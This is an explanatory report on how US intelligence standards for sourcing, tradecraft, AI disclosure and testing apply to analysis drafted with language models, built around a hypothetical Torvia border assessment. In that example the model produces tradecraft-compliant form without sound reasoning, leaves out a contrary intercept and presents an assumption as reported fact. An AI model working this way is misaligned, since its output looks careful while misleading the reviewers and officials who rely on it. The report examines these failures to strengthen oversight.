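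The draft does best on the standard for clear and logical argument. It opens with its main message, is easy to follow, and makes consistent claims. An editor might ask what "limited" means. But the same standard requires a product to acknowledge significant contrary information, and an editor who has only the draft cannot tell that an intercept is missing.

The draft also offers alternative explanations, as ICD 203 requires. A careful manager could find fault with how it dismisses them, since a large exercise also needs brigades and the size of the deployment is therefore weak evidence of its purpose. The standard also calls for indicators, developments that would make one explanation more or less likely. The draft has none, though the model would produce some if given one more instruction. For example, ammunition moving forward would point to an incursion, and empty trains arriving would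 point to an exercise. The manager cannot see whether the alternatives affected the conclusion or whether the model added them because such documents usually have them.

The sentence about the railway meets the relevance standard because it gives a US official a reason to care, provided that US troops still use that railway. The official may have better information about that than the model. The comparison with February is weaker. A product should explain what new information or different reasoning led to a changed judgement, and this one only states that the judgement changed. An LLM could have written the same sentence without ever receiving the February product, but anyone can check the claim by opening that product.

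A map would help here, so the standard on visual information probably applies. The software could draw one, but the map's analytic content would also have to meet ICD 203's other tradecraft standards. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief warns that very polished visuals can convey more certainty than the underlying intelligence supports. For example, a hospital symbol on the map would present an inference from six ambulances as an established fact.

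The draft partly meets the standard on uncertainty. It uses "likely," one of the approved terms for probability, but does not explain why the analyst is uncertain or how strong the evidence is. A model could add both explanations in seconds, but whether "likely" is the right word depends on the exile's honesty and on an intercept that the reader has never seen.

The text of the draft helps a reviewer least in judging the remaining standards, which are source quality, the distinction between evidence and assumption, and accuracy. ICD 203 lists what a description of sources can cover, including a source's access, motives, expertise and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance that an adversary planted it. The draft names no sources. An LLM could add a description of each one in the format that a separate directive prescribes, but it can't include the exile's motives unless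 a report mentions them. The officer who meets him may know his motives but never have written them down.

The sentence about medical units is what ICD 203 calls a linchpin, because without it a few ambulances near a border mean very little. Products should state such assumptions explicitly and explain what follows if they are wrong. Here the assumption is written in the same form as the reported facts on either side of it. If the analyst tells the model to label its assumptions, the model may correctly mark this one, or it may label it as reporting. Either label would look equally careful, and someone would have to go through the forty reports to find out whether it was right.

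Accuracy is the hardest standard to grade, because nobody can know on the day whether Torvia will attack. Even if a month passes without an attack, the judgement was not necessarily wrong, since "likely" leaves a real chance that nothing will happen. Under ODNI's definition of accuracy, the customer should also receive the message "the analyst intended to send", which is hard to apply when a machine writes the draft. An analyst who approves the Torvia draft after a quick read may never have formed a view on whether the incursion would come within a month or within three.

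### How reviewers grade products

ICD 203 establishes two levels of review. Each agency must evaluate its own products, using the analytic standards as the core criteria, and report on the programme to ODNI every year. ODNI's Deputy Director for Mission Integration also runs a review across the IC. Each year the office selects regions or subjects for particular attention, and its reviewers have evaluated hundreds of finished products from all the agencies. The office distributes the rating criteria, reports its findings to Congress and picks out good examples for training. The directive itself contains no rating scale or pass mark.

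An analyst who thinks a product breaks the standards can complain, but must normally start with their own agency's procedures. They can go to ODNI's analytic ombuds once those procedures are exhausted, or if the procedures would not keep the complaint confidential. The ombuds is a senior official who holds no other post in ODNI and can open an inquiry. Complaints matter for AI-assisted work because an analyst may have seen a colleague send out the Torvia draft without reading it, which no evaluator could learn from the finished text.

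Britain's common analytical standards have broadly the same aims as ICD 203. After Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, the government created the post of professional head of intelligence analysis, now based in the Cabinet Office, to oversee standards and training for analysts across government. The main difference between the two countries' standards is their legal basis. Congress required the American agencies by law to have analytic standards, and it receives reports on how well products meet them. The British standards rest on the authority of the profession and the Cabinet Office, without a comparable statute.

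### Why a compliant page is weak evidence

Graders work mostly from finished products. This method was imperfect but made some sense when people wrote the products, because much of the effort of meeting the standards went into the reasoning they are meant to encourage. An analyst usually had to notice an assumption before labeling it, and had to spend some time thinking about the alternatives to write a fair paragraph on them.

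An LLM can produce the required format without doing the analytic work behind it. McMahon gives a sample prompt that instructs a tool to give its judgement and to distinguish between the information in its library, its assumptions and its conclusions. Almost any current model will follow such an instruction and produce the three categories, whether or not it puts each statement in the right one.

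A hypothetical example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that half of all drafts rest on sound reasoning, and that when humans write them, 80 per cent of the sound drafts and 30 per cent of the unsound ones look compliant. A compliant-looking draft then has about a 73 per cent chance of being sound (0.8 divided by 1.1). If a model instead makes 95 per cent of drafts look compliant regardless of the reasoning, that chance falls to 50 per cent, the same as for any draft. The real effect would be smaller, because a model with poor material sometimes writes visibly poor text.

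The problem is older than AI. McMahon cites earlier work by Welton Chang, who distinguished following tradecraft standards from analytic performance. The piece in The Cipher Brief warns that tradecraft can become "performative", a bureaucratic exercise cut off from the mission. Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive who once reviewed the President's Daily Brief, now teaches students to write intelligence products. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, he writes that they soon learn the template is easier than the discipline, which includes defensible sourcing and keeping evidence separate from inference.

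The form is still useful because a draft that fails it almost certainly needs more work, and one that labels its assumptions gives a reviewer particular sentences to check. The danger is treating a pass as proof that the analysis is sound. Ellis announced in April that the CIA plans to have AI compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Such a tool would detect that the Torvia draft lacks indicators. It would not detect the missing trains unless it also searched the forty reports, and even then it could overlook the same intercept for the same reason as the model that wrote the draft.

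Reviewers who examine how a product was made can find problems that grading its text would miss. CIA's *Tradecraft Review 2016 ICA on Election Interference* (2025) examined how agencies had produced their assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. It found that press leaks had suggested a settled conclusion before drafting began, which risked anchoring the analysts to it. An LLM's first draft could similarly anchor an analyst, and the finished product would not show that either.

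### Nineteen withdrawn reports

Human analysts do not always meet these standards, according to their own agency. In a press release on 20 February, the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered 19 products retracted or substantively revised. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that the president appoints, had identified them after reviewing hundreds of finished reports from the previous decade. An internal review led by Ellis reached the same conclusion. The agency said the products did not meet CIA and IC tradecraft standards and were not independent of political consideration.

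The CIA published redacted versions of three of them, one each from the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations. The January 2015 report covered pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, the July 2020 report covered contraceptive shortages during the pandemic, and the October 2021 report covered women's role in recruiting for violent white extremist movements. The Independent's *Trump's CIA pulls 19 intelligence reports*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the agency fully retracted 17 products and pulled two for revision. An unnamed senior CIA official quoted in the article said that the reports dealt with inappropriate topics for the agency and in some cases relied on biased sources, and that the CIA had "retooled" its training for analysts.

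Several former officials dispute the finding. O'Neill read the three reports and found that they made clear judgements, cited reporting, and drew implications without recommending policy. He concluded that the agency had not made its case. Stimson (2026), in *CIA retracts, revises 19 past intelligence assessments deemed politically biased*, relays a New York Times account in which former officials said the reports simply reflected the priorities of past administrations. According to the same account, most of the unpublished reports dealt with diversity, equity and inclusion.

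Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, defends the extremism report on the accuracy of its conclusions. The CIA had judged that women were becoming key players in the movement, with newer roles in propaganda and recruitment. Stabile points to Dallas Humber, who helped run an online terrorist group's propaganda and recruitment and received a 30-year prison sentence in 2025. Her case fits the judgement well, but one case cannot establish a trend. It also does not show whether the report met the separate standard of describing its sources properly.

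Politicians divided along party lines. Senator Mark Warner's office objected in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that intelligence professionals, not a politically appointed board, should decide what counts as valid analysis. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision. Lyngaas (2026) writes in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* that Cotton had been returning such reports to the CIA for years with the comment that they "contain no intelligence".

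Cotton's complaint is about relevance, where two requirements of ICD 203 can conflict. A product should be relevant to its customers, but it must not be shaped to advocate a particular agenda. The 2015 report was relevant because it assessed that Middle Eastern governments' treatment of LGBT people was hindering US initiatives that the administration of the day was pursuing. Choosing a topic because the president cares about it meets the first requirement, but a later president with other priorities can see the same choice as political. The critics have the stronger argument about the three published reports, because the press release does not identify a tradecraft standard that any of them failed, and an unsuitable topic is not in itself a flaw in reasoning. Outsiders cannot judge the other 16, which could be worse.

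The published reports had stood for four to eleven years before the CIA withdrew them. If the agency is right, its reviewers missed serious defects in all that time. If its critics are right, the board and experienced officers judged the same reports by the same standards and reached opposite conclusions. An agency that says its AI-assisted products meet ICD 203 would be relying on this kind of grading. The episode can't be used to calculate an error rate for human analysts, because "hundreds" of reports could mean 200 or 900 and the CIA has not explained how the board chose which ones to read.

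O'Neill also expects the retractions to make analysts hedge more and avoid judgements likely to cause trouble, although ICD 203 warns against avoiding difficult judgements to minimise the risk of being wrong. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and lost security clearances are teaching staff to keep quiet. A survey described in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) found concern at the CIA about political influence on objectivity. These fears also matter for AI-assisted analysis, because a standard that relies on analysts to challenge a confidently worded AI draft works badly if they think it is dangerous to do so.

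### Whether to rewrite the standards for AI

McMahon argued in June 2024 that ODNI should amend ICD 203 before AI tools became routine. He chose two of the nine tradecraft standards, on separating evidence from assumptions and on considering alternatives, and worked out what a generative tool would have to do for an analyst to meet them. The tool would need to mark exactly what it took from its source documents and cite them so that the analyst could recreate the findings. It would also need to report facts without slanting them. His example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through stop lights and the wrong way down a one-way street. The tool should give those details before it describes the driving as evasive, and should cite a basis for that description. By the same test, the Torvia draft should have mentioned the six ambulances and the tents.

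The tool's assumptions would also have to be consistent, and change when new facts arrived. If a later report showed that someone else was driving the car, the conclusion about the suspect should change too. The tool would also have to explain why each alternative was less persuasive than the main judgement. McMahon thinks AI tools may well be able to meet these requirements, but his paper does not report a trial. He also requires a judgement to be plausible and fit the evidence, which is easier to appear to do than to achieve.

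His larger concern is that analysts may no longer be able to separate what an AI tool suggested from what they think themselves. He cites studies of office workers who let a tool's judgement replace their own. He would therefore amend the standard on objectivity to require analysts using generative AI to "rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. They would also have to follow the IC's AI ethics framework and their agency's policies. He also proposes basic AI training for all intelligence staff and a standing working group on AI and the standards. In a further proposal, an exercise, one committee would imagine how agencies will use an AI tool and another would work out how it could contribute to an intelligence failure.

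There is a reasonable case for leaving the text of ICD 203 unchanged. The directive governs products regardless of what the analyst used to make them, and the Torvia draft already breaks several of its standards as written. A rule for "generative AI" could become outdated quickly, or suggest that analysts may trust other software more. McMahon concedes part of this case. Analysts worked with databases and analytical software long before 2007, and he accepts that the duty to describe "methodologies" could cover a note on the use of AI. He also thinks a fair reading of the objectivity standard would make analysts alert to bias from a tool as well as their own. However, he cautions that analysts may not know where in the process software sorted or filtered their material, so they could not reliably disclose it.

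The case for leaving the standards unchanged is strong for those that describe a text and weaker for those that assume a human author. A reviewer can check whether any product separates evidence from assumption. But "awareness of their own assumptions and reasoning" and an analyst's intended message have no clear meaning for a report that an AI system wrote by itself, unless someone adopts its reasoning.

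Part of McMahon's proposal has since taken effect through ICD 505, which in January 2025 made personnel answerable for analysis they derive from AI. But ICD 203 still does not require them to be able to explain the reasoning, as he proposed. Adding that requirement would still be worthwhile, since agencies train and evaluate analysts against ICD 203. To enforce it, reviewers would have to question analysts as well as read their work. An analyst who really owned the Torvia judgement should be able to explain within a minute why ambulances pointed to an attack, and would probably discover in trying that nothing in the reports supported it. The word "independent" is harder to enforce once an analyst has started from the machine's draft.

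The 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief calls for a wider reform. It argues that the standards suit a world of scarce secrets and long written reports, but by 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, was taking in 70,000 new data points a second. Officials can now buy analysis from private companies, so the IC has to show why its own deserves more trust. The piece calls for more weight on usefulness and objects that relevance to decision-makers is only fifth of the nine standards, on page six of eight. This argument is weak because ICD 203 does not rank the nine and makes timeliness one of its five main standards.

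Its proposals on AI are more substantial. Descriptions of sources and methods would also include the data given to a model, a traceable record of the prompts, and the reasons for choosing that model. Agencies would build these standards into their tools. The piece credits ICD 505 with a start on this. It also proposes community-wide standards for using AI to test competing hypotheses at scale and for showing uncertainty in interactive maps and dashboards. For the Torvia draft, a record of the inputs would have been the most useful of these, because it would have shown that the forty reports included the intercept about the trains and that the draft never used it. An analyst would still have to look at the record, and the piece's warning about performative tradecraft also applies to this new paperwork.

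## Citing and labelling what AI contributed

Analysts cite their sources in endnotes so that a reader who doubts a sentence in an intelligence assessment can find the report behind it. ODNI last revised the rules for these endnotes in January 2015, years before LLMs could draft an assessment. In December 2024 it issued a standard for citing AI, and since January 2025 agencies have had to tell recipients when AI has played a large part in the material they receive.

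### From a sentence back to its source

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, usually called ICD 206, covers products based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly, and whenever a judgement, an alternative explanation or a level of confidence depends on a source. The endnote identifies who produced the information and gives the document's date, classification, page number if there is one, and an identifier for retrieving it. It normally gives the title too.

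Either the text or the endnote must also contain a source descriptor, a short account of what makes the source more or less credible. For secret and diplomatic reporting, analysts must take the descriptor from the original report and flag and justify any substantial change. They can write their own for most public material. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary statement on the sources as a whole, covering which matter most and where they agree or conflict.

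In the machine-written warning about Torvia, the claim about a field hospital would need an endnote citing the exile's report. The source descriptor should mention that he belongs to a group hoping for foreign intervention, if the original report includes it. A summary statement would add that satellite images confirm the brigades' position but only one informant reported the hospital. An official who read the descriptor and the summary statement would probably treat the warning more cautiously.

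ICD 206 also directs analysts to cite the most original source suitable for use. If an LLM summarised the exile's report, the analyst should cite the report, not the summary. This is a good rule because it sends the reader to the evidence, but it also means that AI can shape a product without appearing in any endnote. For example, the citations would not show that a ranking tool had put the intercept about the trains at the bottom of the analyst's list. Analysts may add optional background references, which can mention an analytic technique, but ODNI does not let them use these merely to show how widely they searched.

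### What the 2024 standard added

Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 (ICS 206-01), which ODNI signed on 2 December 2024, applies ICD 206 to three kinds of material. Publicly available information is anything open to the public, including by subscription. Commercially available information is data that companies sell or license. Open-source intelligence is what analysts derive from the other two to answer an intelligence question. Federal News Network reports that the standard replaced a non-public 2017 document and covers both classification models and generative AI.

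According to Pangea Research, which has published a detailed guide to the standard, analysts must cite an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed. The guide and a shorter checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01* differ a little in what they list, but together they give these fields:

- the name of the tool or system;
- the model version;
- the settings that affected the output, such as the confidence threshold of an image classifier;
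- the prompt, for generative AI;
- where the training data came from;
- measured performance, such as precision and recall.

If the supplier did not create the data, the citation should also state who owns the original, where it is hosted and what the supplier changed. Suppose the analyst working on Torvia used a commercial news service to summarise local press reports about the railways. An endnote combining these fields with the ordinary ones from ICD 206 might read as follows (the service and its output are invented).

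> (U) Northline Monitor, generative AI summary, "Rail closures in eastern Torvia", output NM-4471, generated 12 March 2026. Extract and source document unclassified. Model: Northline Text 3.2, default settings. Prompt: "Summarise Torvian press reports of rail closures from 1 to 11 March and link each one." Training data: general web text; the supplier gives no further detail. Performance: no published error rate for Torvian. Original data: 42 articles owned and hosted by four Torvian newspapers and machine-translated by Northline. Descriptor: two of the newspapers are state-owned. The analyst compared ten articles with the summary and found one wrong date.

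The most useful parts of this endnote are the last two sentences and the admission that nobody has published an error rate for Torvian. A version number means little to most policymakers, but it would help an investigator who later learned that version 3.2 mistranslated dates. The prompt is useful if it reveals a leading question. In *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post by Babel Street, which sells open-source intelligence tools, the example descriptor consists of a platform's name and a prompt asking for a report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. This shows what the user requested but not whether the citations were real.

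Performance figures from a test can also mislead when the objects sought are rarer in actual use. Precision is the share of a model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the objects sought that it finds. Suppose testers run an image classifier on 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It flags 90 vehicles, 81 of them correctly, so its precision is 90 per cent and its recall 81 per cent. An analyst then uses it on 10,000 vehicles that include only ten launchers. If it makes errors at the same rates, it will find about eight of the launchers and wrongly flag about 100 other vehicles. Its precision will then be roughly 7 per cent, so citing the test figure of 90 per cent would greatly overstate how reliable its detections are in this use.

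How much detail analysts should give readers depends on the product. Pangea Research explains that a full open-source assessment needs descriptions of source quality, whereas a curated product such as a daily media summary only has to identify where each item came from. This lighter requirement is reasonable when a person has picked the items. But media summaries are also among the easiest products to automate, so it may end up applying to products made mostly by machine.

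The standard is less clear about what an analyst should do when an LLM summarises secret reports. A retired Army intelligence officer told Federal News Network that the standard applies to all-source analysis across the IC, which includes products that mix secret and open material. But its subject is public and commercial information, and an LLM's summary of classified reports is neither. Under ICD 206, agencies are to refer new types of source to ODNI, which can then issue guidance. In the meantime, an agency could sensibly use the same AI fields for classified work, but the standard does not plainly require it.

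In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Jason Barrett, the IC's open-source executive, said the standard was the first of several updates and that some people might find it incomplete. Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser, said analysts who used a machine's answers, judgements or scores could now cite how the machine had determined them. That is a strong claim for LLMs, because a prompt and a version number record the conditions under which a model gave an answer but do not explain why it gave that answer.

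ODNI reposted the standard in March 2025, after the change of administration. It probably remains in force because it implements ICD 206 rather than the rescinded NSM-25, although ODNI's archived index of directives has a notice that IC policies are under review.

### Grading a model as if it were a source

Many military and police services grade human sources and their reports with a letter for the source's record and a number for the particular piece of information. This scale is often called the Admiralty or NATO system, and its wording varies slightly between services. ICD 206 uses a written description instead, but the grades show why an LLM is hard to treat as a source.

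| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other, independent sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The two grades are separate because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular claim is true. An officer might give the exile a C, because some of his past reports proved right, and give his claim about the hospital a 3.

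Pangea Research argues that AI fits this way of thinking, with a model's training data corresponding to a human source's access, its accuracy rate to reliability, and its known failures to the source's limitations. The comparison works fairly well for an image classifier that does one task under known conditions, but badly for an LLM. An LLM may summarise English news almost perfectly and do much worse with transcripts of Torvian phone calls, so a single letter grade cannot describe its reliability on both. Training data also isn't access in the ordinary sense, because a model answering from a set of reports relies largely on those reports.

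The number is equally hard to assign when an answer blends sources. An LLM might write that two brigades and a field hospital have moved to the border, taking the brigades from satellite imagery and the hospital from the exile's story. A grade of 1 is right for the brigades but far too generous for the hospital, while a 3 would understate what the agency knows about the brigades. The analyst has to grade each report separately, and then there is no need to grade the model.

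An LLM can also answer the same question differently each time. It might write one day that the hospital "suggests" preparation for combat, and the next day that the hospital "confirms" it. An officer would mark down a human source who did this, or ask what had changed. With an LLM, perhaps nothing has changed, because many systems choose among likely words partly at random. Engineers can reduce the variation by fixing the settings, but the model may then repeat the same wrong answer every time.

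The most dangerous error is false confirmation. Intelligence officers have long worried about circular reporting, in which one claim arrives by several routes and looks like several claims, and AI makes this easier. The exile's report enters a database, and an LLM at one agency includes the hospital in a daily summary, which a second agency stores. When an analyst there asks another LLM whether Torvia has moved medical units forward, it finds both the report and the summary and responds that two reports match. The summary has different wording, a different date and a different agency's name on it, so even a careful analyst may miss the connection.

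Counting the summary as a separate source can greatly change a judgement. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the hospital exists, and that the exile is four times as likely to report it if it exists as if it does not. His report raises the chance to 50 per cent. If the analyst then counts the summary as a second, independent report of the same strength, the chance rises to 80 per cent, although the summary adds no new evidence. Even without AI, the agencies relied heavily on one informant when they wrongly judged that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories.

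The Naval Postgraduate School, which trains US military officers, avoids most of these problems by telling its students that AI output is not a valid source of evidence. Its *Citation Guide* compares the output to personal communication, which readers often cannot consult, and tells students to verify it against credible sources. ICD 206's rule on original sources leads to the same practice for summaries and translations. Citation is harder when the machine produces something that no document contains, such as a match between two faces or a pattern in a million shipping records. The analyst then has to cite the system and needs the fields in ICS 206-01 to do so.

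### What a link proves

Many AI tools now attach links to their answers. In the usual design, known as retrieval-augmented generation, software divides documents into passages and finds those closest to the user's question. It then gives these passages to an LLM and instructs it to answer from them and link each statement to a passage. This helps a great deal with invented sources, because the software can check that every link leads to a document in the collection. The links also save the analyst time, since opening the exile's report takes seconds, while finding it among forty might take half an hour.

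But a sentence can link to a real document that does not support it. The Torvia draft could link "a field hospital joined them on 9 March" to the exile's report, which exists and carries the right date but describes six ambulances and some tents, not a field hospital. Software that checks only whether the link works would accept it. In a long document, the passage given to the LLM may contain the claim, while the next paragraph, which the LLM never received, explains why the reporting officer doubts it. A sentence may also contain two claims and a link that supports only one.

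For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang asked people to compare answers from four public search tools with the web pages the tools cited. The citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they accompanied. Models and search tools have improved a great deal since then, so these are not current error rates. The study is still useful because it separates whether each claim has enough support from whether each citation is relevant, and an analyst has to ask both questions.

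Links to sources don't show what a draft left out. Every sentence in the Torvia draft could have a perfect citation, and the draft could still omit the officer who booked trains to take the brigades home. To notice the omission, an analyst would need to see which reports the software retrieved but did not use, and which it never retrieved.

ICD 505, ODNI's AI directive, addresses part of this. It requires agencies to keep data traceable from an AI system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable" and, where relevant, to design AI so that staff can meet the IC's analytic and sourcing standards. These requirements favour tools that link to source documents over tools that do not, but they don't set a minimum share of sentences that the linked documents must support. Such a minimum would be more useful for an agency to demand from a supplier.

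### The duty to tell recipients

ICD 505 requires agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when IC data is "produced or substantially influenced by IC AI". The rescinded 2024 rule was narrower, requiring a warning only on analysis based solely on AI. ICD 505 covers data as well as finished intelligence, so the recipient may be an analyst in another agency who gets a machine translation of an intercept.

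A notice that AI helped with a document may be most useful to analysts, who can ask for the original recording or have a linguist listen to it. A policymaker can do little with that information. A label that stays attached to a machine summary would also help later analysts and AI systems avoid counting the summary as new evidence. For that, software needs to be able to read the label, and the label has to stay attached when somebody copies a paragraph into an email.

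ICD 505 does not define "substantially". The word plainly excludes a spelling correction and should include a key judgement that an LLM drafted and an analyst lightly edited, but agencies could reasonably disagree about cases in between. If AI translated one intercept out of forty, its influence is small unless the whole judgement depends on that intercept. If AI chose which forty of four thousand reports the analyst read, its influence may be very large, but an agency that only counts AI-written words would give no notice because the analyst wrote the whole product. A better test is whether an AI mistake could have changed a main judgement, though analysts would often have to guess the answer.

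Under ICD 505, agencies need not give notice when operations, the protection of sources and methods, or security prevent it. This exception is reasonable, since a label reading "found by face recognition" on a report shared with a foreign service might reveal a secret capability. The directive requires that the concern actually prevent notice, which on a strict reading excludes cases where notice would merely be awkward, but it does not specify who decides or require a record of the decision. A plain notice that AI contributed, without naming the system, would often protect the secret and still warn the reader. Free public tools are exempt, as they are from the responsibility clause.

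Giving notice of AI use is simplest when a machine makes the entire product. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in June 2025 that the agency had begun sending out AI-generated products using a standard template, with "no human hands" involved. ICD 505 clearly requires notice for these products, subject to its exceptions, and a template allows the agency to put the same notice in the same place every time. The label on such an imagery product could also state the time of the image, the model version, the threshold for reporting an object, and how often the model was right in similar terrain. A reader looking at a forest image labelled "six probable launchers, no analyst review, tested in desert only" would know to ask how reliable the model is in forests.

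### What readers do with a label

Experiments on the public suggest that an AI label alone may have little effect on what readers believe. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages arguing for particular policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that shift or how accurate people thought the message was.

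Schilke and Reimann found a clear effect on a different outcome, trust. In the 13 experiments reported in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), people who disclosed that they had used AI for a task were trusted less than people who did not disclose it. The two results are compatible, because a reader can think less of an author for using AI and still be influenced by the argument. This is a bad combination for an intelligence agency, since disclosure hurts the honest analyst's standing without better protecting the policymaker. It also gives analysts a reason to decide that AI did not "substantially" influence their work.

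Neither study tested officials reading intelligence, who have more at stake and can send questions back to the author. The studies also didn't test whether labels help readers trust accurate statements and doubt inaccurate ones, which is the result an agency should want. A label that made officials equally suspicious of the claims about the brigades and the hospital would be no improvement, because the satellite images are sound.

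If the CIA attaches the same label to every product once its planned AI co-workers are in place, officials will learn to ignore it, as people ignore cookie banners. Agencies could keep labels useful by distinguishing a few kinds of use, such as translation, drafting and fully automated production, and by stating whether a person checked the result against the original reports.

### Disclosing prompts and keeping a log

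In June 2026 Pfaff proposed that products separate what AI contributed from what people contributed, and disclose the prompts. In the Torvia warning, this separation would have marked the unsupported sentence about medical units and combat as the model's own, and a manager who saw the label would have known to ask the analyst what evidence supported it.

It is easiest to separate the analyst's work from the model's in a first draft. By the third, the analyst may have rewritten the model's sentence, asked the model to shorten the new version, and accepted half of the result. Software can record who typed which words, but an idea may still be the model's even after the analyst has replaced all the model's words. It would be more practical to mark the origin of each main judgement and each assumption, and leave the rest of the prose unmarked.

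Citing prompts is valuable because a question can push a model towards an answer. "Explain why Torvia is preparing to attack" will produce a more alarming draft than "What are the brigades doing?", and a reader who sees only the draft cannot tell which question the analyst asked. However, a session may contain fifty prompts, along with hidden instructions from the tool's developer. Prompts can also be more secret than the product. One that mentions the train booking would reveal that the agency had intercepted the officer's call. ICD 206 lets analysts omit parts of an endnote that would raise the classification of the text, and many prompts would probably qualify.

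An auditable log of analytic work avoids some of these difficulties. The system would record which reports it retrieved, which of them the analyst opened, every prompt and answer, and the changes between drafts. Policymakers would never see the log, but a manager or inspector could consult it when a judgement looked doubtful. ICD 505 already requires AI systems to be auditable for performance and compliance, and agencies to audit them periodically. Because these audits check the system, agencies would need a further rule requiring them to keep a record that explains how a particular assessment was produced.

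If analysts know that managers can read every question in such a log, they may stop asking naive or unpopular ones, which are often the ones worth asking. A foreign spy who obtained the log would learn what the agency knows and where it is uncertain. Access rules could limit both problems, for example by allowing access only after a complaint or a serious error.

The agency would also have to keep the log long enough for later reviewers to use. ICD 206 requires agencies to keep a record of cited sources that may change or disappear, including transcripts of chat sessions, for at least a year. For products with a stated time horizon, the period is that horizon or five years, whichever is shorter. The three reports that the CIA withdrew and published in February 2026 were between four and eleven years old. If analysts had written them with an LLM and the agency had kept only the minimum record,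 the reviewers might have had the finished text and endnotes but not the conversation that produced them.

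## Testing AI systems before analysts rely on them

An endnote that names a model and its version helps a reader only if someone has tested that version on similar work. Since January 2025, ICD 505 has required US intelligence agencies to test their AI systems, but the agencies have published very little about how well the systems perform.

Testing before approval starts with a specific description of the job. Testers need something like "summarise up to fifty Torvian-language reports for an analyst who will read the important ones", rather than "summarise reports", so that they know which language and volume to try and how the output will be used. They then collect examples that the developers did not use to train the system, have specialists work out the right answers, and check the system's answers against them. They also compare the system's score with a baseline, usually the agency's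 current method. A translation tool that garbles one sentence in twenty may still be worth having if the alternative is a three-week wait for a linguist.

Monitoring is harder once analysts are using the system, because nobody has worked out the right answers in advance. An agency can watch for indirect signs of trouble, such as a sudden jump in the number of alarms or in the share that analysts dismiss. It can also rerun the original test at intervals, or mix examples with known answers into the daily workload. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief recommends clear thresholds for pausing, restricting or removing a tool. Agencies should set these before release, because after six months the staff will have built their routines around the tool and a pause will be much more disruptive.

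### Why most alarms can be false

Image detectors are the easiest systems to test. Testers need to measure precision (the share of alarms that are right), recall (the share of real targets found), and the false-positive rate (the share of images without a target that the detector flags).

Precision falls as targets get rarer, and in a very large search it can fall close to zero. Suppose an agency runs a detector over 1,000,000 images, of which 100 show a launcher. The detector has 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

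| | Launcher present | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, a precision of about 0.9 per cent. An analyst who treated every alarm as a sighting would be wrong more than 99 per cent of the time, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise the detector as 95 per cent sensitive.

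The same detector is still useful for sorting. If an analyst needs 30 seconds per image, checking every alarm takes about 84 hours, while checking all million images would take more than 8,000. Agencies can also run a second detector on only the flagged images. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 90 launchers and 100 false alarms would remain, and precision would rise to 47 per cent. In practice, detectors trained on similar pictures tend to make the same errors, such as flagging the same fuel truck as a launcher, so the gain would be smaller.

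Nobody has a reason, though, to look at the images of the five missed launchers. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, associate director for operations at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said in June 2026 that analysts run computer vision first and that it helps them know "which images to look at" (MeriTalk, *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*). The agency then feeds their observations back into its AI systems. If analysts mostly see what the detector picked out, that feedback will correct its false alarms much more often than its misses. An auditor checking unflagged images at random would have to look at roughly 200,000 of them, on average, to find one launcher. Planting images of known launchers takes far less work as a way to measure recall.

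Small tests can also create false confidence. A detector that finds 19 of 20 launchers has a measured recall of 95 per cent, but with so few examples its true recall could plausibly be from about 75 to nearly 100 per cent. Agencies often have few pictures of the rare weapons they care about most, so this uncertainty is hard to avoid, but they can at least report it with the score.

### What makes a language model harder to test

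Summaries are harder to grade than a detector's answers, which are either right or wrong. A summary of forty reports on Torvia can have nine accurate sentences and a tenth that is slightly too strong, and omit the trains booked to take the brigades home. To grade it, testers have to split it into separate claims, check each against the reports, and list what a good summary should have included. Specialists do this slowly and disagree about borderline cases. Another LLM can do the grading in seconds, but it may miss the same things as the LLM that wrote the summary, so testers need to compare a sample of its grades with those of people.

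Testers also have to run each question many times, because the answers vary. If a model leaves out the train intercept in one run out of ten, a single trial will probably miss the fault, but thirty runs would reveal it about 96 per cent of the time. Detecting rarer faults, such as invented facts, takes even larger tests. After 300 summaries with no invented facts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. In an agency that produces a hundred summaries a day, that would mean several summaries with invented facts each week.

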